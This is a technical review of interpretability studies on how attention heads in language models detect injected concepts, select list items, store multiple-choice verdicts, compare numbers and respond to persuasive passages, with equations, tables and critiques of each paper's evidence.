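Asking the model which sentence contains the injection avoids this bias. Llama-3.1-8B could pick the altered sentence out of ten with up to 88% accuracy if the injection was in an early layer. To examine attention, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2. On every trial, all 32 heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the altered sentence.

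This is poor evidence for specialised heads. If every head in a layer responds, the injection has probably made the keys at those positions unusual for almost any query. The researchers also measured only the change in attention and did not switch any heads off, so the model's output may not have depended on the heads that responded.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of a whole attention layer in Gemma3-27B with its average from runs without an injected concept. This had very little effect on detection. They also trained probes to separate concepts the model detected from those it missed, using the residual stream before and after each of 50 promising heads added its output. On average, adding a head's output did not change the probes' accuracy.

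The feed-forward blocks mattered more. Replacing the output of the layer 45 block reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Macar and colleagues describe many features that each respond weakly to an injection and together suppress "gate" features that normally promote the answer "No". Restoring the gate features to their usual activity cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers replaced only one attention layer at a time, so they could not rule out heads in different layers that can compensate for one another. They say the role of attention remains unclear.

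The placement of the injection may explain why attention seems unimportant here. Lindsey's injections continued while the model answered. If the same is true of the Gemma experiments, the altered vector was already at the position that had to produce the answer, and no head needed to move it there. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removes the injection before the model generates any text, so information about it has to pass through attention heads. According to Macar and colleagues' summary of that study, the Qwen model could still detect the earlier injection, and its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work.

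*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the heads involved. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and asked the model which token had changed. Averaged across six sets of labels, Qwen3-4B named the right token in 54% of trials, LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten. These figures are for concepts the researchers chose because the models located them well.

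They searched the middle layers for a set of 32 heads whose combined outputs most affected whether the model reported a change. They call these "gate heads" (unrelated to the gate features in Gemma3-27B). One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position the model names. When the gate heads received outputs from an injection at one token and the router heads received outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' token in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3% to 5%.

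The router heads attend to the token just after the altered one, and an intervention gives direct evidence that this attention affects the models' answers. When the researchers redirected it to a different candidate, the models most often named that candidate instead, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

For the gate heads, Zou and colleagues split the change in each attention score into two parts:

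$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta K_t \cdot q^{I} + K_t^{0} \cdot \Delta q}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $K_t^0$ is the key at position $t$ without an injection, $\Delta K_t$ is the change in that key, $q^I$ is the query with the injection, and $\Delta q$ is the change in the query. Removing the first part lowered accuracy more than removing the second. The heads therefore respond mainly because the injection changes the keys, and less because it changes the query at the final position.

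This also helps to explain why models locate some concepts better than others. For concepts that the models located well, the largest component of the change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for other concepts, but the query responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. A model can fail to report a large change if the query is insensitive to the direction of that change. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance.

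These heads differ from concordance heads in two ways. Their query comes from the end of a prompt that always asks for the same thing, so they search for a kind of key instead of testing whether two parts of the text agree. The injection also changes the values they read, whereas in Haiku's banana prompts only the amount of attention to "banana" differed. Removing just the five largest components of the change this causes in each gate head's output reduced reports almost as much as removing the whole change. Zou and colleagues have not yet intervened directly on the match between queries and keys, so that match has so far only been correlated with successful detection.

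## Selection tasks: testing items or reading a stored verdict

Picking an item from a list, like finding an altered token, requires a head to search the prompt for one kind of key. For list selection, researchers have intervened directly on the queries and keys. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, tasks such as finding the fruit in "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen". At the end of the prompt, a small set of heads had queries that encoded the requested category, and these heads attended to "Peach". These are the filter heads mentioned earlier, named after the "filter" function in programming, which applies a test to each item in a list and returns the items that pass.

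An attention pattern like this can arise in two ways. If the question comes after the list, the model processes the items before it has the question, so a later head has to test them. If the question comes first, the model can test each item while reading the list and store the verdict at that item, so the later head only has to find the verdict, not test the item itself.

### Moving a query from one prompt to another

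The main experiment uses two prompts, each a list followed by a question. The source prompt asks for a fruit. The destination prompt asks for a vehicle and has a different list, which also contains a fruit. The researchers saved a head's query at the last token of the source prompt, then ran the model on the destination prompt with that query in place of the head's own. Head 19 in layer 35 normally attends to the vehicle in the second list, but with the saved query it attended to the fruit. Only the query had changed, so it must carry the request.

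Transplanting one head's query usually doesn't change the model's answer, partly because other filter heads still carry the original request. Head 19 in layer 35 had the largest effect, raising the target item's logit (its score before conversion to probabilities) by about 3.5. The next most effective head raised it by about 1.4.

To find heads that work together, Sen Sharma and colleagues trained a mask with one value $m_h$ for each head, which determines whether that head receives the source query:

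$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\, q_h^{\text{source}} + (1-m_h)\, q_h^{\text{destination}}$$

Each $m_h$ is 0 or 1 in the finished mask. Training minimised

$$-\,\ell(c^{*}) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c \ne c^{*}} \ell(c) + \lambda \sum_h |m_h|$$

where $\ell(c)$ is the logit of item $c$, $c^{*}$ is the item in the destination list that fits the source request, and $n$ is the length of the list. The last term penalises large sets of heads. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the mask selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. They are mostly in the middle layers. The search did not use attention patterns, but the combined attention of the selected heads consistently fell on the items that fit the request.

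The researchers then measured a causality score, the share of cases where the transplanted queries make $c^{*}$ the most probable item in the destination list. They chose prompts in which the source answer, the destination answer and $c^{*}$ were all different, so copying an old answer counts as a failure. The score was zero when they transplanted the queries of 79 random heads, so a score of 0.5 is a large effect and not the result of guessing.

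The query could encode a particular answer instead of a category. If the source answer is "plum", a query that encodes "plum" would probably match "apple" better than "watch". To test this, the researchers used source prompts whose lists contained nothing that fitted the request. The score was still 0.80, so the heads don't need a specific answer to search for. They sometimes carry over the position of the source answer. Averaging each query over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions reduced this problem and raised the scores by 7 to 10 percentage points.

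In a further experiment, the researchers transplanted the source query and then swapped the keys of $c^{*}$ and an item that fitted neither request. The model chose the unsuitable item in 78.3% of cases. The heads' values stayed in place, so a head that matched the fruit's key at the position of an item such as "watch" read the content of "watch".

Adding the queries for two categories, such as fruit and vehicle, made the model choose an item from either category in 65% of cases. The score is linear in the query, so this is roughly what we should expect:

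$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}})\cdot k = q_{\text{fruit}}\cdot k + q_{\text{vehicle}}\cdot k$$

Sen Sharma and colleagues describe the result as a logical "or", but their lists contained only one item that fitted either request, so the experiment doesn't show how the heads would score an item that fitted both. A true "or" would score it the same as any other match, whereas the sum would probably score it higher.

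### Which properties the heads can test

The researchers located the 79 heads using object categories, then transplanted the same heads' queries for other kinds of requests. They repeated the work in Gemma-27B, an open model from Google, using the same method to locate a separate set of heads.

| Requested property | Llama-70B | Llama-70B with a reminder | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | not reported | 0.824 |
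| Person's profession | 0.836 | not reported | 0.770 |
| Landmark's country | 0.576 | 0.670 | 0.410 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.305 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | not reported | 0.018 |

The scores for countries and nationalities are low even though Llama-70B answered at least 99% of these questions correctly without any intervention. This is probably because the model has not always retrieved the relevant fact by the time it finishes reading the item. The "reminder" in the table, a sentence before the list such as "Recall the nationality of these people", raised the scores by about 10 points. Since the reminder came before the items and the heads were the same, it probably worked by adding the right information to the keys.

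This agrees with Lee and colleagues' results for a smaller Llama model, where filter heads also seem to rely on categories that earlier layers stored at the items. The properties filter heads can test therefore depend largely on what those layers store.

The rhyme score of 0.041 is harder to interpret. The researchers also show examples in which the heads fail to pick out the right items when the request concerns spelling or alphabetical order, and they conclude that filter heads deal with meaning. But they chose these 79 heads for their effect on object categories, so the score shows a limit of these heads, not of attention heads in general. A different set might handle sounds, as does the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches "gleam" with the line after "dream".

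The queries transfer well between languages. In Gemma-27B, queries moved between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai prompts scored 0.76 to 0.85, about the same as within one language. The heads also exist in smaller models. For object categories, the score was 0.826 in Llama-8B and 0.856 in Gemma-9B, although the heads in these models transferred a little less well to other tasks.

### Finding a match and reporting that one exists

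To test whether the model needs filter heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled them on six tasks. They did this by making the heads attend only to the first token of the text when processing the last token of the prompt. For each task, they disabled the heads that the mask had selected for it and tested only prompts that the model normally answered correctly.

| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without as many random heads |
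|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick the letter of the matching item | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Answer whether a match exists | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model clearly needs these heads to select an item. The last row is more relevant to judgments of correctness, because the answer to "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?" is a verdict rather than an item. Disabling the heads had almost no effect on this task. A model can therefore use one mechanism to find a match and another to report that there is one.

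But the case for separate mechanisms is weaker than the table suggests. By design, the 21 heads in the last row are not among the heads in the first row, since the mask selected them separately. Transplanting their queries had little effect even within the existence task, so the search found no heads that carried the request at the last token of these prompts. Disabling 21 heads of doubtful importance doesn't directly test whether the model needs the 79 heads that select items. The paper includes examples from all six tasks in which those 79 heads focus on matching items, so they may find the kitchen appliance even if the answer depends on something else.

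The test might also happen earlier in the prompt. The ablation disabled the heads only at the last token, but the words "kitchen appliance" come after the list, so a head at those words could look back for a match and record the result. The concordance heads in Haiku work this way, checking at the stated colour rather than at the end of the prompt. The existence question might use some of the same 79 heads at a different position. Disabling them at every token of the question would test this.

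Attention alone is not enough for counting because attention weights sum to one, so a head that finds three matches writes roughly their average, not their sum. Suppose each match scores 3 points higher than an attention sink and no other token receives attention. The matches then receive 95% of the attention in total if there is one, 98% if there are two and 98% if there are three. A later layer could easily distinguish one match from none, but could hardly distinguish two from three. Some other mechanism has to do the counting, and Llama-70B counted correctly in only 67% of cases even before the intervention.

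By the standard set at the beginning, filter heads compare properties but do not check them when they select an item. Later layers use the item the heads find, just as they use the token an induction head copies. A model would be checking if it used the amount of attention to determine whether there is a match. We would most expect to see this in the existence task, but that task has so far produced no evidence of it.

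### Testing items as they are read

Llama-70B picks the right object 99.3% of the time whether the question comes before or after the list. But when Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted queries between prompts with the question first, the causality score fell almost to zero. So with the question first, the model must rely on something other than the request in those queries.

They proposed that the model tests each item as it reads it and stores a match flag in the item's residual stream. At the end of the prompt, it looks for the flagged item. Programmers call this eager evaluation, as opposed to lazy evaluation, which delays a computation until its result is needed.

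Their first test removed the flags by replacing the residual stream at every item with activations for the same word in a neutral text that contained no request for a category. Accuracy fell to 46.1% with the question first, but stayed at 96.1% with the question last. So when the question comes last, the model relies little on information about the surrounding prompt stored at the items. Even with the question first, 46.1% is well above what guessing would give for a list of several items, so the model probably has another way to find some of the answers.

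Removing information can disrupt a model for many reasons, so a stronger test is to plant a flag on the wrong item and see whether the model chooses it. Take an invented list of a peach, a scooter, a piano and a knife, in a prompt that first asks for the fruit. The experiment has four parts:

1. Replace the residual stream at "piano", in every layer, with activations from a prompt that asks for a musical instrument. "Piano" now carries a flag.
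2. At every other item, use activations from a prompt that asks for something the item is not. None of these items has a flag.
3. At the last two tokens, replace the residual stream in one layer with activations from a prompt that asks for the vehicle.
4. Repeat the third part for each layer in turn, and record the model's scores for the items.

The third part introduces a competing request or, in late layers, a finished decision. If the model tested the items at the end, it should choose the peach or the scooter. When the researchers made this replacement in early or middle layers, the model instead consistently chose the equivalent of the piano, which matched neither question. When the question came last, inserting the flag made almost no difference. The researchers report similar results for Gemma-27B.

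This is strong evidence that the model stores the result of a test on each item as a flag and uses it later, but it doesn't show which component performs the test. The experiment replaces whole vectors in all layers, so it does not isolate a direction for the flag or show how the flag gets there. A head at "piano" could attend to the question only when the item fits it, which would make it a concordance head. Or a head could copy the requested category to every item, and a feed-forward block could then make the comparison. In either case, attention has to carry information from the question to the item.

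The two strategies can also operate together. Moving queries from question-first prompts to question-last prompts gave a score of 0.398, so the queries still contain some of the request even though the model mostly relies on flags.

Some of the paper's informal examples suggest that a model may store verdicts before anyone asks for them. The researchers wrote paragraphs that mixed true and false sentences, then added a request to identify the false information. The 79 heads attended to the last tokens of the false sentences, including one that credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with a book called "The God Delusion". The request came after the sentences, so it could not have affected how the model processed them. A single attention score is unlikely to establish who wrote a book, so the keys probably already differed between true and false sentences, and the heads responded to that difference.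 The researchers show only a few examples and give no success rate, but of the tasks in their study, this one comes closest to judging whether a statement is correct.

### "Correct answer" features in multiple choice

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to judge which option is right and then produce its label, such as "B". Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied this task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), and much of the later work builds on theirs. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and raise the probability of that letter. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the end of the right option's text and supply information to the queries of the correct letter heads.

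Lieberum and colleagues also asked whether the labels themselves carry a verdict. They split each query and key into its average over many prompts, $\bar{q}$ or $\bar{k}$, and its deviation from that average, $\tilde{q}$ or $\tilde{k}$:

$$q\cdot k = \bar{q}\cdot\bar{k} + \tilde{q}\cdot\bar{k} + \bar{q}\cdot\tilde{k} + \tilde{q}\cdot\tilde{k}$$

Only the fourth term distinguished the correct label. If the query were always the same and one key contained the answer, the difference between the labels would appear in the third term. The query therefore changes with the answer and specifies something like "the second item", while each key indicates its own place in the list. The model must have selected the answer before these heads ran.

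This does not explain how the content gatherers find the right text. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that their queries contain a compressed version of the question, which matches the content of the right option. That would make the content gatherers similar to filter heads, but the researchers did not test the idea.

Kamath and colleagues found a different mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their question about the end of the Second World War had the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Partly because of the Chinchilla study, they had expected the model to copy the label "B" to the tokens for 1945 and then attend to those tokens because of a "correct answer" feature. The QK attributions supported the part about attention and showed two contributions on the query side. One came from features that are active when the model needs to give a multiple-choice answer. The other came from the constant bias,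 which corresponds to the third term in the equation above and gives the heads some tendency to attend to correct answers regardless of the prompt.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" features in the keys. They suppressed these features on the tokens for option B and, in further experiments, also added them to option A or option C. The model's answer changed with the steering, which they regard as confirmation of the mechanism. The experiment resembles planting a match flag but is more specific, because it changes particular features instead of the whole residual stream.

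The steered tokens ran from the start of one option's text to the start of the next option's, so they included the next option's label. The verdict on "1945" may therefore be spread over several tokens, including some after the option.

The study shows how the model uses the verdict, but not how it determines that 1945 is right. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features depend on features at "1945" that represent the end of the war and on features at the question, but error nodes hide the information that moves between positions. A concordance head could make that judgement, as could a feed-forward block that recognises a combination of facts.

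In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show that a model can store the right verdict and still choose the wrong option. Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, but the answer-selection heads often attended to the wrong one.

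The cause was a second interaction in the same attention scores. A query feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted negatively with key features for harmful content, which reduced attention to the right option. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features. Suppressing this query feature restored accuracy to 93%. Goel and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, but the results are a reason for caution when inferring a model's judgment from where its heads attend, because an attention score can combine a verdict with other considerations.

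There is also evidence for stored verdicts in open models. In multiple-choice questions, the line break after an option is a natural place for a verdict, because the model has just read the whole option. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2024) identified "select-and-copy" heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe these heads as attending to the line break after the right option when the question comes before the options.

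Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the verdict in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes on school science questions to predict, from the residual stream at these line breaks, which option the model would choose. The signal is not specific to science questions, because the same probes perfectly separated right from wrong options, in middle and late layers, on a task where the model only had to copy a colour from the question.

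They also tested whether the model uses this signal. Suppose the right answer, "white", is option A in one prompt and option C in a second prompt that swaps the two labels. The researchers took the strength of the signal at option A in the first prompt and inserted it at option A in the second, where that option is wrong. They did the same at option C. This restored 87% of the original preference for the letter A in the Llama model and 45% in the Qwen model. Matching the options by content instead, so that the signal from "white" was inserted at "white", had almost no effect.

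Wong and colleagues suggest that the signal is tied to the label more than to the content, but a signal that only marks an option as correct would produce the same result. If "white" is right in both prompts, it already has a strong signal, so inserting the same signal changes nothing. Inserting it at a wrong option marks that option as correct, and the model then favors its letter. On this reading, the experiment adds a verdict to another option by changing only one direction, and is therefore a close open-model counterpart to the steering in Haiku.

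Not every decodable verdict has this effect. After the last option, other probes could predict the winning option's position from the residual stream, but patching the information they found there changed almost nothing. Patching was effective only at the last token before the answer. From the probes alone, one could easily have concluded that the model acts on a decision it has already made at the end of the list.

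### When the options come before the question

*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that stored verdicts cannot be the main mechanism, because some models answer well even when the options precede the question. In that order, a model cannot mark the right option while processing it, because the question has not yet appeared.

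The post also gives an example where the question comes before the options. It asks which hand wins at rock-paper-scissors, so the verdict on the first option depends on the second. The model can't reach a complete verdict at the first option, but it could still store one at a later token. Wong and colleagues found some evidence of this, since activations at an option's label varied with whether the previous option was correct.

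The experimental part of the objection is more challenging. The post uses three combinations of model and question type for which accuracy was at least 90% in both orders: school science questions with Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, vocabulary questions with Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, and finding a given word with Llama 3.2-3B. For each order, it lists the heads that together made up 80% of the direct effect on the right answer, meaning the effect of a head's output on the final scores without passing through later components. The two lists were nearly identical, and the heads with the largest effects ranked the same in both. Since the model relies on the same heads even in the order where it cannot store a verdict, perhaps it does not need a stored verdict in the other order either.

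The author acknowledges several limits. The argument rules out stored verdicts as a general explanation, but a model could still use them in some cases. The experiments cover only one family of models. More importantly, a list of heads with large direct effects leaves out components that act through other components, and the same heads could take part in two mechanisms.

These last two limits seriously weaken the objection. Heads with a large direct effect are near the end, where the model turns its choice into a letter. In Chinchilla, the correct letter heads receive something like "the second item" in their queries, and they would work the same way however earlier layers had identified that item. So we should expect a large overlap even if the model finds the right option in completely different ways.

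The overlap would also be unsurprising for heads that attend to the options' content. An attention score is a sum of interactions, so one head can respond both to a match between the request and an item's category and to a stored verdict. The match is available in either order, but the stored verdict is available only when the question comes first. The same heads would therefore appear in both orders, although the information that directs their attention would differ. The findings on filter heads make this plausible, since their queries still contain part of the request when the question comes first, even though the model's choice then depends mostly on the flags.

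Sen Sharma and colleagues' work also explains how a model can answer without stored verdicts when the options come before the question, by testing the options at the end. In their lettered version of the task, which uses this order, disabling 45 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 0.4%. The post is right that "correct answer" features cannot explain such cases, but this does not conflict with the Haiku result, because the question came first in that prompt.

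The choice of examples may also hide some of the benefit of a stored verdict. The author finds that most models are slightly less accurate with the options first, and considers the difference small. But the experiment requires 90% accuracy in both orders, which excludes the cases where order matters most. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy on the science questions in the experiment fell from 98.6% to 91.8% when the options came first. It fell from 80.8% to 44.4% on another set of questions, which the author left out of the head comparison. A stored verdict might account for part of that gap, though an unfamiliar format could also make the questions harder.

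Researchers could better compare what the shared heads read by planting a verdict on a wrong option in both orders and measuring whether the heads move their attention to it. If they do only when the question comes first, the heads have two functions. If planting a verdict has no effect in either order, the objection would be much stronger for these models. Wong and colleagues' probes already provide a direction to plant in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the three models in the post.

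## Evidence from head outputs: what is written after a check

A head that checks a property must write a signal that later layers can treat as "correct" or "incorrect", whereas a head that selects an item only needs to copy it. The checking head's OV circuit can make that signal only from the content of the positions the head attends to.

### Three accounts of the signal

We can split the vector at the attended position $j$ into three parts:

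$$x_j = c_j + g + r_j u$$

Here $c_j$ is specific to the item, like features for bananas, and $g$ is what all such items share, like features for nouns in general. The number $r_j$ is a verdict that earlier layers have stored along a direction $u$, such as a match flag, and it is zero if they have stored none. The head's output from this position is then

$$A_{ij}\left(W_{OV}\,c_j + W_{OV}\,g + r_j\,W_{OV}\,u\right)$$

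Each term could be the source of the correctness signal. In the *transformation* account, the OV circuit turns the attended attribute into something else, perhaps "banana" into "yellow", which later layers can compare with the stated colour. In the *fixed-signal* account, the head uses the generic part and writes nearly the same vector whenever it attends, so the verdict is encoded by which head attended. In the *copied-verdict* account, earlier layers have already computed the verdict and the head copies it.

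An experiment could distinguish these accounts by replacing the content at position $j$ with the content of another item $k$, while keeping the attention weights fixed. The head's output would change by

$$A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\left[(c_k - c_j) + (r_k - r_j)\,u\right]$$

The generic part cancels, which gives the following predictions:

| Account | New item has the same stored verdict | New item has the opposite stored verdict |
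|---|---|---|
| Transformation | signal changes with the item | signal changes with the item |
| Fixed signal | almost no change | almost no change |
| Copied verdict | almost no change | signal reverses |

The order of the text sometimes shows that a head can't have copied the result of a check from the token it attends to. In the banana prompts given to Claude 3.5 Haiku, "banana" comes before the colour, so its vector can't contain the result of comparing the two. The same is true of consistency heads, which attend from the final answer back to the equation.

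For Haiku, this leaves the other two accounts. Both may be partly right, since the "plausible properties" feature received input from features for bananas and from features for nouns in general. A fixed signal would be simpler for later layers to use, because they would need to detect one direction instead of one for each item. However, the interventions on Haiku don't distinguish between the two accounts, because they changed the heads' queries or scaled their outputs.

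### Comparing two numbers

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, examined what heads write when a model compares two numbers. They asked six open models 1,000 questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and selected the models that answered at least 98% correctly. They made pairs of prompts by swapping the two numbers, so that the answer to one was "Yes" and the other "No".

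The researchers copied the output of one head at a time, at the last token, from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the outputs of heads 5 and 7 in layer 24 closed 37% and 20% of the gap between the model's scores on the two prompts. The next best head closed 7%. The same two heads had the largest effects for both two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

The first principal component of each head's output, the direction along which that output varies most, clearly separated true comparisons from false ones. Adding multiples of this direction to the head's output changed the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" roughly in proportion to the amount added, and often flipped the answer.

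Patching individual paths between components suggested a circuit with two branches. Head 12 in layer 20 had the largest effect on heads 5 and 7. Head 5 then contributed most to a feed-forward unit in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and head 7 contributed most to one in layer 31 that promotes "No".

The outputs of both heads differ between true and false prompts, and steering either head can move the answer in both directions. The heads therefore may not fit the fixed-signal account, even though there appears to be one head for true comparisons and one for false ones. Principal component analysis also can't distinguish a head that writes one vector at two strengths from a head that writes two opposite vectors, because it subtracts the average output first. For example, outputs of $0.95v$ and $0.05v$ become $0.45v$ and $-0.45v$.

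Attention weights are never negative, and both numbers pass through the same $W_{OV}$, so a head with a fixed attention pattern can add information about the two numbers but can't subtract one from the other. It can separate the prompts this cleanly only if its attention changes with the numbers, or if earlier layers have already compared them or encoded them with opposite signs. This counts against a simple transformation of the digits. The head could still be writing a fixed signal or copying the result of an earlier comparison, since these heads act after both numbers have appeared.

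Bhardia and colleagues argue that the heads create the signal and don't just pass it on. Their evidence is that the first two principal components of the residual stream didn't separate true from false before layer 24 but did before layer 25. This is weak evidence, because the components with the most variance may not be the ones that separate true from false. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along each of two directions unrelated to the answer. Along a third direction, true prompts are at +1 and false ones at −1, with little noise. The third direction separates the prompts, but its variance is only about 1, so a plot of the first two components would miss it. A linear probe would be a better test.

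If the researchers plotted the residual stream at the last token, where the heads write, they could not have seen any result of the check stored at the second number, where the heads may read.

The meaning of the signal is uncertain too. In every prompt with the answer "Yes", the first number is larger, so the signal could mean "the first number is larger", "the statement is true" or "say yes". Prompts with "<" would separate the first meaning from the other two, and asking whether the comparison is false would separate "the statement is true" from "say yes".

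### The same task in other models

The other Qwen models gave similar results, but the Llama and Gemma models did not. The table gives the share of the score gap that the two strongest heads closed in each model.

| Model | Layer of strongest head | Strongest head | Second head | Separation visible before that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 37% | 20% | no |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 | 32% | 28% | no |
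| Qwen3-4B | 22 | 33% | 17% | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 22% | 13% | no |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15 | 23% | 9% | yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 25 | 8% | 7% | partly, from layer 18 |

In Llama and Gemma, the strongest heads therefore seem to pass on or amplify a result that already exists, as the copied-verdict account predicts. This finding is firmer than the one for Qwen, because a visible separation shows that the information is present, but the information can also be present without one. Part of the difference between the families could be that the signal appears equally early in all of them but accounts for less of the variance in Qwen.

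Bhardia and colleagues also conclude that Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads. The scores support this for Gemma, but in Llama the strongest head stands out from the second more clearly than in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama and Gemma models are the two largest in the study and the only two labelled as instruction-tuned, so they differ from the others in more than family. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a head found in one model has a counterpart in another, even if both models answer almost every question correctly.

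### Persuasion and multiple-choice answers

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, came closer to distinguishing the accounts because they intervened on attention and content separately. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They used patching only on questions where the passage made the model switch to that answer.

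A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In Llama 3, the strongest was head 24 in layer 17. Its outputs formed four clusters, one for each option, roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron. A successful passage moved the output from the correct option's corner to the wrong option's, and few outputs fell in between.

The head only had to copy which option it attended to, because the vectors at the option tokens, where it reads, already formed four clusters along the directions that its OV circuit uses. The leading components of the residual stream before the head showed little trace of the options, so examining only those could have wrongly suggested that the head computes the choice. The argument that Qwen's heads create the "greater than" signal could be wrong for the same reason, if the signal is already present where those heads read.

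The researchers then replaced the head's attention pattern with the one from the neutral prompt but left its values unchanged. This raised the average probability of the correct option by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 for replacing the head's whole output. Persuasion therefore affects this head mainly by changing where it attends, with only a small effect through its values.

The attention depended largely on a single direction in the option tokens, which the researchers call the option-routing feature. Increasing it in an option's key made the heads select that option more often, while adding it to the values had a negligible effect. This is evidence against the copied-verdict account for these heads. The option tokens contain something like a stored preference, but the QK circuit uses it to direct attention, and the OV circuit passes on only the option's identity.

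Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. But these heads select an answer, so they don't need to write a correctness signal. A head that supplies the answer to a yes-or-no question would have to write either the result of the check or a signal that represents it.

### Opposites and suppressed copies

OV circuits can transform what they read. Antonym heads, for example, turn a word into its opposite. A 2024 analysis of 13 open models with up to 3 billion parameters passed 108 common words through each head's OV matrix and checked which word came out strongest. The best head in Pythia-1B gave the listed opposite for a little over 60% of the words, and 11 of the models appeared to have antonym heads.

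The largest eigenvalues of these OV matrices tended to be negative, as one would expect if the heads reverse some directions, such as the one from cold to hot. Under the transformation account, replacing "hot" with "tall" at the attended position should change the output from "cold" to "short".

Heads that appear to favour true answers are more relevant to checking. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, used prompts that state something false and then start the same sentence again: "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Earlier work had found heads that push models away from the false word and towards the fact. The researchers multiplied the attention that two of these heads in GPT-2 gave to the false word. Multiplying it by ten raised the number of factual answers on 10,000 prompts from 412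 to 5,274, but multiplying it by 100 reduced the number to 70.

These heads could be detecting falsehood or suppressing any word that the model is about to copy. To find out, the researchers put the correct word in the first sentence. If the heads detected falsehood, multiplying their attention by ten should then have had little effect, but it reduced GPT-2's correct answers to less than 70%. It had a similar effect in Pythia-6.9B, which mostly output "the" or "also" when it didn't give the fact. The researchers conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

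This fits the transformation account, because the head writes something like the negative of whichever word it attends to. It also shows how researchers who tested only false statements could mistake copy suppression for a check. But multiplying attention by ten can produce weights that a softmax never would, so the normal effect of these heads is smaller.

Suppressing a wrong word does not by itself supply the right one, so GPT-2 also needed another source for the answer. With the attention multiplied by ten, it gave the fact in 71% of cases when the fact was part of the subject's name, but in only 23% of the others.

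The effects also depended on the category of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, head 5 in layer 24 promoted the copied word for some categories and the fact for others. These effects nearly cancelled on average, so a search over mixed prompts would probably miss this head. A head that wrote a fixed signal would vary in this way only if its attention changed with the category.

### Finding features in what heads write

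Researchers can look for correctness signals more systematically by training a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of a layer's heads. Before the autoencoder applies its threshold, the activation of each feature is a sum over heads and attended positions:

$$p_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h}\,\left(e \cdot W_{OV}^{h}\,x_j\right) + \text{constant}$$

Here $e$ is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. The sum shows which heads activated the feature and from which positions, and it separates the amount of attention from the effect of the content. For a "discordant statements" feature, one could calculate the bracketed term for "banana", "tomato" and "sky". Similar values would suggest a fixed signal, and very different values would suggest a transformation.

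*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary work with such autoencoders at Anthropic. Most of the features were interpretable, but adding them to attribution graphs helped less than the researchers had expected. Many resembled features already in the graphs. The same feature could also come from different heads on different prompts, and the features did not explain why heads attended where they did.

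The researchers generally preferred another tool, the multi-token transcoder, which models both the content that moves and the route it takes. Leaving out a term for information that stays at its own position, it approximates the output of an attention layer as

$$y_i \approx \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \left(\sum_h \ell_{f,h}\,A_{ij}^{h}\right) a_f(x_j)$$

Each feature $f$ has an activation $a_f$ at the position being read, loadings $\ell_{f,h}$ that combine the attention patterns of several heads, and a direction $d_f$ that it writes at the current position. One feature attended to items that broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. This resembles detecting a conflict, though the report gives no evidence that later layers use the result as an error signal.

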